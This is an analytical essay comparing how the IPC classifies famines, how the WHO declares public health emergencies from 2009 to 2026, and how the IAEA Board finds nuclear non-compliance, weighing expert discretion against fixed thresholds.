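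An important limit of both studies, which Hemmat and colleagues acknowledge, is that a committee may have reasoned carefully in private and published a thin summary. The published statements are therefore good evidence that outsiders could not check the reasoning, but weaker evidence that the reasoning was arbitrary. The apparent improvement since 2020 is based on only two committees.

Hemmat and colleagues recommend a standard interpretation of the criteria. This would help most with "extraordinary", which committees have used in several senses. However, an interpretation precise enough to remove the committees' discretion would need something like a minimum number of countries or cases, and famine classification shows what can happen to such numbers.

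### Three thresholds for famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a partnership of agencies that grades hunger on a five-phase scale, with famine as the highest phase. An area is in famine, according to a fact sheet from the IPC (2024), when it reaches three thresholds:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished
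- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease

In an area of 500,000 people, the last threshold means 100 deaths a day. The IPC accepts that many people will have died by the time anyone declares a famine. A PHEIC depends on risk, so in principle the Director-General can declare one before much harm occurs. Famine thresholds are easier to state exactly because they describe harm that has already happened, although the IPC also publishes projections and warnings of famine risk.

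A working group in the country normally makes the first analysis. If it finds famine or cannot agree, a Famine Review Committee of independent experts examines the evidence. One of the IPC's global partners can also request a review. The IPC insists that it only classifies food insecurity and that governments and international agencies declare famines, though few people outside the system observe this distinction.

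A famine finding can rest on "solid evidence" or "reasonable evidence". Solid evidence means clear evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths. Reasonable evidence means clear evidence that an area has reached two of the three thresholds, plus the analysts' judgement that it has probably reached the third. So the numerical system also relies on expert judgement where data are lacking.

The experts do not always feel able to make that judgement. In May 2024 the committee reviewed an analysis of northern Gaza by FEWS NET, a famine early-warning network. The committee found the analysis implausible because the supporting evidence was uncertain and did not converge. The World Peace Foundation (2024) quotes the committee's conclusion that it was "unable to make a determination" about whether the area had passed the thresholds.

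### Sudan, 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 the committee concluded that there was famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near El Fasher in Sudan's North Darfur. Fifteen months of war had severely restricted access to the area. The committee feared that conditions were similar in other camps around El Fasher, but its finding covered only Zamzam.

In December 2024 Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC. The next day the committee reported famine in two more of the El Fasher camps, Abu Shouk and al-Salam, and in part of the Nuba Mountains. The suspension did not stop the finding because the committee doesn't need a government's consent. Restrictions on access probably delayed it more, since the committee had first voiced its fears about the neighbouring camps five months earlier. In November 2025 the IPC reported famine in the city of El Fasher itself and in Kadugli, in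 South Kordofan.

### Gaza, 2025

Aid organisations planned a household survey in Gaza during the ceasefire of January to March 2025, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out. Analysts had to rely on screening, in which health workers measure a child's upper arm with a tape.

On 29 July 2025 the IPC issued an alert that hunger and malnutrition had passed the famine thresholds. UN News' *In Gaza, mounting evidence of famine and widespread starvation* (2025) listed "Famine confirmed" among its key points, although the alert was not a classification and the committee had not yet reviewed the evidence on deaths. The analysts who prepared the full classification could not reach a conclusion on deaths and left that question to the committee.

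On 22 August the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) concluded that famine, with reasonable evidence, was occurring in Gaza Governorate. It judged conditions in neighbouring North Gaza to be similar or worse. The analysts estimated that 40% of households in North Gaza faced catastrophic hunger, compared with 30% in Gaza Governorate, but they could not classify malnutrition there. The committee recommended no classification for North Gaza because it had too little evidence, although the area was probably the worst off.

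Israel disputed the 15% threshold that the committee used for malnutrition. The usual 30% threshold applies to a child's weight for height, but the committee relied on arm measurements, which generally identify fewer children. In September 2025 COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) called the use of 15% a misuse of the threshold and part of a pattern of distortion. COGAT, the Israeli body that coordinates the entry of supplies into Gaza, helped to control the conditions being measured.

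The IPC Famine Review Committee replied in December with *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025), which cited nine surveys from the Middle East. These indicated that malnutrition measured by weight for height was 1.9 times as common as malnutrition measured by arm circumference. Dividing 30% by 1.9 gives 15.8%, close to the 15% the committee used. The committee had applied the same figure in Gaza since March 2024, and in four of its five reviews it did not find that malnutrition had reached the famine level.

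This convincingly answers the charge that the committee lowered the threshold in order to find a famine, but the 15% figure still depends on judgement. The committee accepts that other ways of calculating the ratio give somewhat different results, and a ratio of 1.5 would put the equivalent threshold at 20%. The screening data could also be biased in either direction. They often leave out children already under treatment, which makes malnutrition look rarer, but malnourished children may be more likely to come for screening, which makes it look more common. The committee judged that on balance the data understated malnutrition. A government that dislikes the finding can contest each of these steps separately.

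The committee also described a cycle in Gaza in which restrictions on supplies raised malnutrition, an IPC alert or analysis followed, and more supplies then usually entered. Malnutrition moved away from the famine thresholds, and after a few months supplies fell again. The committee did not attribute a motive to anyone. But a party that controls the supplies and knows the thresholds could avoid a famine finding by relieving hunger just enough to stay below them, which could keep people close to starvation for a long time.

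By 19 December 2025, after a ceasefire in October, the IPC no longer classified any part of Gaza as in famine. The committee stood by its August finding and warned that the risk persisted.

### When nobody can count the deaths

In a hypothetical camp of 100,000 people, a survey finds that 28% of households face an extreme lack of food and 34% of young children are acutely malnourished, so the camp has passed two of the thresholds. The threshold for deaths would be 20 a day, but the authority that controls the camp will not let anyone see the burial records.

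If the rule required measurements for all three thresholds, the analysts could not conclude there was a famine, however many people were dying. The IPC's rule lets them use other evidence. Suppose nurses at one of the camp's three clinics report eight deaths a day. If the other two clinics are similar, the camp's total is 24, which is above the threshold of 20. But the total could be well under 20 if this clinic serves the hungriest district. The analysts have to decide which is more likely, and critics will call their decision a guess.

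The refusal may itself be evidence. Suppose the analysts put the chance that deaths have reached 20 a day at 60%. They also think that the authority would block the count nine times in ten if deaths were above the threshold, and three times in ten, for ordinary security reasons, if they were below it. Once the authority has blocked the count, the chance becomes

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 82%.

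These figures are invented, and the result depends on the gap between nine in ten and three in ten. In a war zone where the authority would keep investigators out regardless, its refusal is not evidence either way, and the chance stays at 60%.

A tougher rule would treat a threshold as met whenever someone deliberately blocks its measurement. An authority would then gain nothing by hiding burial records. But the rule would produce some false findings, and it could be abused. If two armies are fighting over a camp and one of them would be blamed for a famine there, the other has a reason to keep investigators out.

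Under the IPC's reasonable-evidence rule, blocking one measurement may not prevent a finding, but blocking two probably does. The committee made no finding for North Gaza, where the analysts could not classify malnutrition and had little evidence about the population in general.

### Delay under discretion, obstruction under numbers

The main advantage of expert judgement is that a committee can treat a lack of knowledge as a reason to act. The Zika committee recommended a declaration partly because so much was unknown, whereas the famine committee left North Gaza unclassified for much the same reason. But discretion also let the Ebola committee wait after accepting that the outbreak was extraordinary and could spread, and nobody could prove that it had broken a rule. A body that wants to delay can nearly always find a respectable reason under a definition like that of a PHEIC.

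Fixed numbers leave fewer excuses once the data exist. They also make a finding more credible when the same threshold has produced negative results before, as it did in Gaza. But they reward whoever prevents the measurement, which in a famine is often the party with the most to fear from the result. Danger or poor planning can also prevent measurement and delay the finding, even when no one intends to deceive.

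One way to reduce both problems is to use numbers to determine when a body must decide and judgement to determine what it decides. Annex 2 already does this for notification, since two yes answers start a 24-hour deadline. The IHR have no equivalent for the declaration. A rule could require the declaring body to decide and publish its reasons within a fixed number of days once two of three indicators had passed their thresholds. It could also count a blocked measurement as a passed threshold, but only for setting this deadline. Obstruction would then bring the review forward, and the body would have to defend any delay in public. The body could still decide not to declare, and governments might start to ignore the reviews if many ended that way.

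## Declaring in time at the WHO, 2009–2026

The International Health Regulations (IHR) set no deadline for declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and the time the WHO takes has varied widely. Its fastest declaration, for Ebola in May 2026, came 12 days after the first alert, while an earlier Ebola declaration took 350 days. The 2026 outbreak has nevertheless grown to more than three times the size of the earlier one.

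### How a declaration comes about

If a government has notified the WHO of an outbreak, or confirmed one, and it looks serious enough, the Director-General consults that government and convenes an Emergency Committee. Its members come from a standing roster of experts, and the affected state should nominate at least one of them. The committee hears from the affected governments, deliberates in private and advises the Director-General, who usually decides within a day or two. A declaration comes with non-binding temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers as they leave an affected country.

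A declaration can be delayed before or after the committee first meets. Only the Director-General can convene the committee, and no rule specifies when. In 2014 the committee on West African Ebola advised a declaration at its first meeting, more than four months after the outbreak became public. The committee on the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in Kivu, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), met much sooner but advised against a declaration three times.

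Article 12 also offers a shorter route. If the affected state agrees that there is an emergency, the Director-General can declare it and ask the committee afterwards what to recommend. No Director-General used this route until 2026.

| Emergency | First report | Declared | Days | Cases at declaration | Deaths at declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 | About 25 confirmed; over 850 pneumonia cases in Mexico City | 59 suspected |
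| Polio | No clear start | 5 May 2014 | – | 68 that year | Not reported |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 1,711 | 932 |
| Zika and microcephaly | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 94 | About 4,800 suspected cases of microcephaly and related defects | 76 |
| Ebola, Kivu | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | About 2,500 | About 1,700 |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | About 7,800 | 170 |
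| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | Over 16,000 | 5 |
| Mpox, second emergency | 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 265 | Over 15,600 in the DRC that year | 537 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo) | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected | About 80, mostly suspected |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. Polio had never stopped circulating. Counting from Brazil's confirmation of the Zika virus in May 2015 would make the delay about 270 days, but the emergency concerned the babies born with abnormally small heads, whom Brazil first reported in October. The DRC had reported mpox for decades, so the second mpox emergency is dated from a WHO notice about the disease's expansion there.

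The table leaves out three events for which committees met but no declaration followed. The committee on MERS, a respiratory disease found mainly in the Middle East, met ten times between 2013 and 2015. Other committees considered yellow fever in 2016 and a smaller Ebola outbreak in the DRC in May 2018. None of the three spread around the world, which makes the refusals look sensible but doesn't prove that the committees judged the risk correctly at the time.

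### Influenza in 2009 and the charge of a false alarm

Margaret Chan, Director-General from 2007 to 2017, convened the first Emergency Committee on 25 April 2009 and declared an emergency the same day. On 11 June she announced a pandemic, using a separate WHO scale that measured a virus's spread, not its severity.

Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, and governments were left with far more vaccine than they could use. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than six million people. Some governments' vaccine contracts took effect when the WHO announced a pandemic, so critics asked who had advised the WHO to announce one. In 2010 a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger. The BMJ reported that experts who had helped write the WHO's earlier guidance on pandemic drugs had taken money from the drugs'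 manufacturers. The WHO could not easily answer its critics because it had kept most committee members' names secret to protect them from outside pressure.

Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the official review, which reported in 2011. His committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but it criticised the WHO's secrecy, its poor disclosure of conflicts of interest, and its failure to consider severity when describing a pandemic. The WHO has since published the names of emergency committee members.

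The critics had a better case against the pandemic announcement than against the PHEIC. When Chan declared the PHEIC, about 7% of the pneumonia patients reported in Mexico City had died, and laboratories had found the same new virus in two countries. Nobody could yet know that doctors had missed many mild cases. Researchers later estimated that about 150,000 to 575,000 people died in the first year, while laboratories confirmed some 18,500 deaths. The estimated range is close to the toll of seasonal influenza, but the victims were much younger. So declaring the PHEIC was reasonable, although the vaccine orders that followed the pandemic announcement were excessive.

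### Why the WHO waited in 2014

At the end of March 2014, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity treating patients in Guinea, called the Ebola outbreak unprecedented. In June it warned that the epidemic was out of control. Chan didn't convene a committee until 6 August.

Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press in 2015 are unusually direct evidence of the reasons for the delay. Senior officials were discussing a declaration by early June. A memo to Chan on 10 June warned that the affected countries might see a declaration, or even a committee meeting, as a "hostile act" and cooperate less. Officials also worried about the countries' economies and the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Some commentators think the criticism after 2009 had made Chan cautious. That is plausible, but the documents provide better evidence that officials feared offending governments.

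An independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. The officials could reply that keeping the governments' cooperation was a medical as well as a diplomatic consideration, because they needed it to treat patients. But the definition of a PHEIC makes no exception for cases where a declaration would offend governments. By June the virus had spread through three countries, and the officials had evidence that met the definition. Outsiders rarely see officials' memos, so they are unlikely to find a much clearer case of politicization.

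It is much less clear what an earlier declaration would have achieved. On 16 September, almost six weeks after the declaration, the United States announced that it would deploy about 3,000 troops, and the UN set up an emergency mission three days later. In the second half of July, before the declaration, Ebola had reached Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, and infected American aid workers. Either event could also have moved governments to act. Adam Kucharski and colleagues later estimated that opening the extra treatment beds in Sierra Leone one month earlier would have prevented 12,500 more infections. This is good evidence for faster treatment, but it does not show whether an earlier PHEIC would have brought the beds any sooner.

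### Three refusals over Kivu

The committee had detailed case counts when it met about the Kivu outbreak in October 2018 and in April and June 2019, so missing information does not explain the delay. It advised against a declaration each time. By the June meeting the outbreak had crossed into Uganda, where a five-year-old boy and his grandmother had died. Preben Aavitsland, the acting chair, said that the committee saw "really nothing to gain by declaring a PHEIC" and potentially a lot to lose. The committee mainly feared that other countries would close their borders and cut off trade.

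Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, thought a declaration would have been justified. He expected it to bring political support, money and better security for health workers. In July a patient reached Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. The committee changed its advice, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan, declared an emergency on 17 July.

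A week later the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response, three times what it had already provided. This counts against Aavitsland's view that there was nothing to gain. But the government and its partners were already drafting the plan that the Bank would finance, so some of the money would probably have come anyway. Vaccination had also begun before the declaration, and by mid-July health workers had vaccinated more than 150,000 people with a vaccine that was still experimental.

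### A lost week and a lost month in 2020

The WHO picked up the first reports of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its Emergency Committee met on 22 January 2020 and split about evenly over whether the outbreak was an international emergency. Tedros asked the members to meet again the next day, but they remained divided and he did not declare one. By 30 January almost all of them supported a declaration. Confirmed cases had risen that week from about 580 to about 7,800, partly because China was testing more people.

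In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a declaration by 22 January 2020. The US government had accused the WHO of deferring to China, but the panel put more of the blame on the IHR, which it considered too conservative for a fast-moving respiratory virus. It recommended that the WHO take a more precautionary approach.

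The panel's harshest criticism was of the response after the declaration. It called February 2020 a lost month because most governments watched the epidemic instead of preparing for it. The WHO lost eight days before declaring an emergency on 30 January, and many governments then lost four weeks or more. Governments that ignored that declaration would probably not have acted promptly on one made on 22 January.

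### Overruling the committee on mpox

In June 2022 most members of the mpox committee advised against a declaration, although the disease had appeared in dozens of countries where it did not normally spread. On 21 July nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Tedros declared an emergency two days later, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support. Opponents stressed that very few patients had died and that a declaration could stigmatise gay and bisexual men, who made up most of the cases. Tedros replied that the virus was spreading rapidly around the world in ways that scientists did not yet understand.

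He had the stronger argument under the written criteria, because they set no minimum number of deaths. New cases began to fall during August, but this is weak evidence that the declaration worked, because many men at risk had already reduced their number of sexual partners and some countries had started vaccinating. The declaration had a more lasting effect on procedure, because nobody could now assume that a divided committee would prevent one.

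### Ebola in May 2026

Health officials in northeastern DRC began to suspect Ebola in mid-April 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). On 30 April the laboratory in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province, tested the first samples with GeneXpert, an automated machine that looks for viral genes, and found no Ebola. The virus was Bundibugyo, a rare species of Ebola virus that the machine cannot detect, as WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) later reported.

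On 5 May the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri where four health workers had died within four days. A rapid response team investigated on 13 May. On 15 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus, and the government declared an outbreak. WHO (2026) also records that Uganda confirmed a case the same day in a man who had come from the DRC, and a second on 16 May in a traveller with no apparent connection to him.

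Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 May. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out his reasons under each element of the definition. The DRC had only eight confirmed cases, but these came from just 13 samples, which suggested that many more people were infected. The two unconnected travellers in Uganda also suggested wider spread. No vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo had been approved, and fighting in Ituri was likely to hamper the response. Tedros also decided that the event was not a pandemic emergency, the higher level of alert.

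Tedros declared the emergency before convening a committee. In remarks on 20 May (WHO, 2026), he said that no Director-General had done this before, and explained that he had consulted both countries' health ministers and saw a need for urgent action. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, and the WHO issued temporary recommendations on 22 May.

Skipping the committee therefore saved about two days. Two days matter when an epidemic is growing fast, but they are few compared with the months the WHO lost in 2014 and 2019. The shorter route also depends on the affected states agreeing that there is an emergency. The DRC and Uganda cooperated, and Tedros thanked them for their frankness, but a government that disputed the emergency could have forced him to go through the committee first. He also risked his credibility, because if the committee had disagreed on 19 May, the WHO would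 have had to defend an emergency declaration that its own experts rejected.

The epidemic kept growing. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) reports that confirmed cases in the DRC rose from 33 to 105 in the week to 24 May, and Tedros put the figure at 344 on 3 June (WHO, 2026). In August the committee expressed "grave concern" about the epidemic's growth (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). When Tedros opened the third meeting on 17 November, he reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in 67 health zones across eight provinces (WHO, 2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives an updated count for that date of 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, which makes the epidemic second in size only to the West African one.

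### Detection, declaration and response

The virus had probably been spreading for at least six weeks before anyone identified it. The first known patient fell ill on 24 April, but the outbreak must have begun earlier if officials were already worried in mid-April. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) cites an estimate by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the first infection occurred around 1 April, and a Red Cross statement that three of its workers were probably exposed in late March. Monitoring of public reports had picked up several clusters of similar illness in the region in March and April, although one had tested negative for Ebola and another remained unresolved.

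The outbreak was larger when it became public than any previous Ebola outbreak at that stage, with about five times as many reported cases as in West Africa in March 2014. The unsuitable test was an important cause, and a negative result may have been worse than no result because it gave doctors a reason to look for another disease. Samples also had to travel to Kinshasa through an area where fighting made transport difficult. Critics have blamed cuts in US aid for weakening surveillance, but nobody has yet shown how much the cuts delayed detection.

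The WHO had less room to be faster, since only two days passed between confirmation and declaration. Some critics say it should have gone public before 15 May, and it could have done so. An emergency declaration on 5 May would have been harder to defend, because the illness in one district was still unidentified and Ebola tests had been negative.

If infections doubled every two weeks early on, an outbreak caught ten days sooner would have been about 60% as large when the response began. If a working test had identified the virus in mid-April, a month before the actual confirmation, the outbreak would have been less than a quarter as large. These are rough estimates because the doubling time is assumed. Reported cases doubled in the ten days after 15 May, but this was partly because a better search found infections that had already happened.

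But late detection can't be the whole explanation, because the epidemic was still producing 400 to 500 new cases a week in November, six months after it became widely known. Uganda faced the same virus under the same declaration. It had recorded 20 cases by 8 July, 15 of them imported, and detected no new ones after 16 July. The comparison is imperfect because Uganda started with far fewer infections and had no war in the affected area, but it makes the outcome in the DRC hard to attribute to anything about the declaration.

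Results also varied within the DRC. By November health workers had stopped rapid transmission in Mongbwalu, Rwampara and most of the other early centres, according to a joint statement by the UN and its partners, reproduced in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). The standard measures apparently worked where teams could apply them for long enough, while the virus spread to places where they could not. *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (Cullinan, 2026) reports the WHO's warning about armed conflict. Poor management made matters worse. Some health workers had not been paid since August and went on strike, according to Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*.

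Two-thirds of confirmed deaths were occurring outside treatment centres in November, which means that teams were still finding many patients too late or not at all. Late detection set the response back at the start and remained one of its failures. The speed of the declaration explains very little of the death toll, although nobody can say exactly how many deaths were caused by the initial late detection and how many by the later failure to find patients in time.

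### What a declaration brings

Supporters of early declarations argue that a PHEIC changes behaviour by bringing an outbreak prominent news coverage, giving ministers a reason to spend money, and showing donors that the danger is not merely local. Tedros said in May 2026 that he had acted partly to mobilise an international response.

A declaration triggers very little automatically. Tedros approved $3.4 million from the WHO's contingency fund after the declaration, bringing the total to $3.9 million, so the fund had already released $500,000 before it. The World Bank's pandemic insurance scheme, which operated from 2017 to 2020, did not use PHEICs as a trigger. For Ebola, it required a minimum number of deaths in a second country, and it never paid out its insurance money for the Kivu outbreak.

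The United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Gates Foundation pledged support soon after the 2026 declaration. But on 28 May the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, complained that pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million in a week, Think Global Health reports. In July the WHO had less than half of the funding it needed, according to CNA's *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026).

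By September pledges had reached about $2.9 billion, including help in kind, ten times the figure in late May. There had been no new declaration in between, which suggests donors were responding to the rising death toll at least as much as to the WHO. In November Africa CDC's director-general, Jean Kaseya, said that two-thirds of the total had still not been disbursed (Yeni Şafak's *Africa CDC warns two-thirds of pledged Ebola funds remain undisbursed*).

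The remaining third is roughly consistent with Africa CDC's claim that donors had paid out more than $900 million. Aid organisations said they had received only about a third of that, according to allAfrica's *L'ONG NRC demande «une approche plus globale et inclusive» dans la riposte* (2026). They are not the only recipients, so the gap doesn't prove that money went missing. But a doctor who leads a council of aid groups in the DRC said he could not reconcile the official figures with the strikes and the lack of treatment centres.

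With the money that arrived, the number of laboratories able to test for the virus rose from two to more than two dozen, and close to 2,000 treatment beds were available by November. MSF's *Ebola in DRC* nevertheless described the outbreak as out of control at six months.

Earlier emergencies also provide only partial evidence for the supporters' view. Money came within a week of the declaration in 2019, but troops took almost six weeks in 2014, and in 2020 most governments waited until March to act. After the second mpox declaration, in August 2024, the DRC did not begin vaccinating for more than seven weeks. The outbreak was also getting worse in every case, so the declarations may not have caused even the prompt responses.

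The best-measured reaction to a PHEIC is border restrictions, which the WHO advises against. RTTNews' *Ebola Cases More Than Double In 3 Months In DR Congo* (2026) reports that Tedros was still complaining about blanket restrictions in November 2026. A government can close its border in a day with its own officials, and its voters will feel safer, whereas treatment centres in Ituri take months to build, depend on outside funding and need safe roads.

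The tools available before a declaration may matter more than its date. In Kivu, Tedros declared an emergency after 350 days, and the outbreak ended with 3,481 cases, but health workers there had been using a vaccine since the first weeks. In 2026 he declared one within 12 days, but there was no approved vaccine.

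## Separating the inspectors' report from the political vote at the IAEA

The WHO Director-General can declare an emergency even if an expert committee advises against it. The IAEA's Director General can only report inspectors' findings to the Board of Governors, whose member states vote on whether they amount to non-compliance. Between 1991 and 2011 the Board found six states in non-compliance. It made no finding against South Korea or Egypt, although both had failed to declare nuclear work.

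### From an inspector's question to a vote

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements and samples, satellite images, and intelligence from other governments. If something does not match, they first ask the plant's operator or the national regulator. Most problems are minor, such as broken equipment.

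Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, shows that staff must use judgement long before any vote. In North Korea's case, the first gap was 60 grams of nuclear material, less than the 100 grams the Agency technically treats as a discrepancy. One inspector, Olli Heinonen, wanted to tell the Director General anyway because he strongly suspected there was more, and after considerable debate the staff did so.

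The Director General can then summon the state's ambassador, write to its government or visit its capital. The Secretariat prefers to settle a case quietly, partly because its own first judgement may be wrong. If quiet efforts fail, the Director General reports to the Board, often orally at first. Technical staff brief the governors, and the Secretariat also learns from these briefings how strong a conclusion the Board would accept.

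Thirteen of the Board's 35 seats are designated, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024). These go mainly to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the Agency's full membership elects the other 22. The Board usually meets five times a year and tries to reach consensus. When it cannot, it decides by a simple majority, not counting abstentions. No state has a veto, and an accused state on the Board can vote on its own case.

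### Article XII.C and paragraph 19

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". It must also report the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the non-compliance within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, or suspend the state's rights as a member.

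The Board's duty to report non-compliance to the Security Council begins only when the Board makes a finding. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* stresses that the Statute uses the word "shall" for this duty. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, accepts in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that the Board may decline to make a finding, and he notes that the Statute sets no deadline for the report that follows one. The Board can therefore keep a case away from the Council by avoiding the word "non-compliance".

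Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the model for safeguards agreements under the NPT, also allows the Board to make the same reports when inspectors are "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. Diversion means using material for weapons when the state has promised to use it peacefully.

The Agency can find that a state diverted nuclear material, or only that inspectors could not verify that it had not, a result the state can help bring about by refusing access. In *IAEA safeguards* (2022), John Carlson, who formerly ran Australia's safeguards office, traces paragraph 19 to negotiators who doubted that the Agency could ever prove diversion and wanted the Board to be able to act on sufficient suspicion. He argues that the word "may" was meant to give the Board this power, and that it does not let the Board keep a finding to itself.

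In 1992, for example, inspectors analysed plutonium that North Korea had declared and found that the dates did not fit its account. North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, but the inspectors could not show where the rest was or what it was for. In September it kept some of them out of facilities at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. The Agency would have had to trace the missing plutonium to a weapons programme to prove diversion, but it needed only the mismatched dates and the refusals to show that it could not rule diversion out. The Board eventually relied on both clauses, and the title of the IAEA's *Report By the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* refers to both North Korea's non-compliance and the Agency's "inability to verify".

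Paragraph 19 moves much of the burden of proof to the state. If a state has failed to declare material, Carlson writes, the Agency at first presumes that the failure may be part of a diversion, and the state has to show otherwise. An outright refusal to cooperate can justify a finding by itself. But the Board must consider the assurance that safeguards have already provided, and must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Carlson adds that the evidence must make diversion more likely than not, so the Board cannot treat an unknown purpose as proof of guilt. An explanatory IAEA booklet describes what sounds like a lower standard, under which the Board needs only to find that there is "a case to answer".

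Paragraph 19 does not state either standard. Read literally, it would let the Board report a state because of a technical problem that was nobody's fault. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that the Agency could not verify that India and Pakistan were not diverting fuel from two reactors, but made clear that he was not reporting a breach. Pakistan, for example, had begun making its own fuel, which its agreement did not cover. Both governments then accepted additional safeguards. They had an older type of agreement without paragraph 19, but their cases show why the Board should look at how a state responds to a gap in verification before drawing conclusions from the gap.

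### "Failure", "breach" and "non-compliance"

Hans Blix, Director General from 1981 to 1997, concluded in his 1991 report that Iraq had not been in compliance, and used the word "non-compliance" about Romania a year later. In 2003, with Iran under investigation, the Secretariat decided it no longer had to use the word.

Later reports used several substitutes. Under Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, the Secretariat wrote that Libya was "in breach of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement, and used similar words about Iran. It wrote that South Korea had "failed to report" experiments and called this "a matter of serious concern". It called Egypt's "repeated failures" only "a matter of concern". The Board later found Libya and Iran in non-compliance, but not South Korea or Egypt.

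Goldschmidt calls the difference between a breach of an obligation to comply and non-compliance "a distinction without a difference", and he considers the South Korean and Egyptian failures clear non-compliance. The Secretariat's milder wording made it easier for the Board to do nothing, but probably did not decide the outcome by itself. The Secretariat may have chosen that wording because it thought the cases less serious, or because it had learned from its briefings that the Board would not support a finding of non-compliance.

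The dispute is about who should draw the legal conclusion. Carlson argues in *Defining Noncompliance* that inspectors should say whether they think the facts amount to non-compliance, that the Director General must pass on their view, and that the Board then makes its own decision. Findlay approves of the 2003 change because it leaves the verdict to the Board and protects the Secretariat's reputation as a neutral technical body.

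Carlson has the better reading of the Statute, which makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance". His approach would also make politicization easier to detect, because a Board that declined to make a finding after inspectors had concluded that a state was in non-compliance would have to disagree publicly with its own experts. When inspectors report only "failures", the Board can decline without contradicting anyone. The ambiguity has also helped accused states. Iran claimed that the Board had no legal basis for reporting it to the Security Council because the inspectors had never concluded that it was in non-compliance. Goldschmidt replies that the report on Libya did not contain the word either, although Libya had admitted to a secret weapons programme.

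### Five findings and two cases without one

| State | Evidence | Time to decision | Board's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Secret weapons-related programme | About 2 months from first post-war inspection | Non-compliance, 31–1, with 3 abstentions | Inspectors dismantled the programme under an existing Security Council mandate |
| Romania, 1992 | About 100 milligrams of plutonium, separated in 1985 | About 7 weeks from disclosure | Non-compliance, without a vote | Report to the Council for information |
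| North Korea, 1993 | Plutonium that did not match its declaration; refused access | About 10 months from first inspection | Non-compliance, 28–2, with 4 abstentions | No UN sanctions until 2006 |
| Libya, 2004 | Secret enrichment programme; weapon design documents | 12 weeks from Libya's announcement | Non-compliance, without a vote | Report for information; the United States eased sanctions |
| South Korea, 2004 | Undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments | About 3 months from disclosure | No finding | By its report for 2007, the Secretariat had concluded that all material was in peaceful use |
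| Egypt, 2005 | Undeclared material, facilities and irradiation experiments | Under a year from first clues | No finding | Inspectors continued their checks |
| Syria, 2011 | Destroyed building, very likely a reactor; refused access | 3 years from first inspection | Non-compliance, 17–6, with 11 abstentions | No action by the Council |

The finding against Iraq is a poor test of the procedure. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm in April 1991, after the Gulf War, and had in effect already assumed that Iraq was violating the NPT. The United States wanted to keep the Board out of the case because Iraq was a member, but Blix reported to the Board anyway. All five permanent members of the Security Council sponsored the resolution, and Iraq cast the only vote against it.

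Romania's new government discovered that scientists under Nicolae Ceauşescu, the dictator overthrown in 1989, had separated a tiny amount of plutonium, and it invited inspectors to confirm this. ElBaradei later wrote that the government wanted to discredit Ceauşescu further. Blix gave the Board a single oral report, and the next day its chair announced that the Board was satisfied with the corrective action and wanted the Security Council informed.

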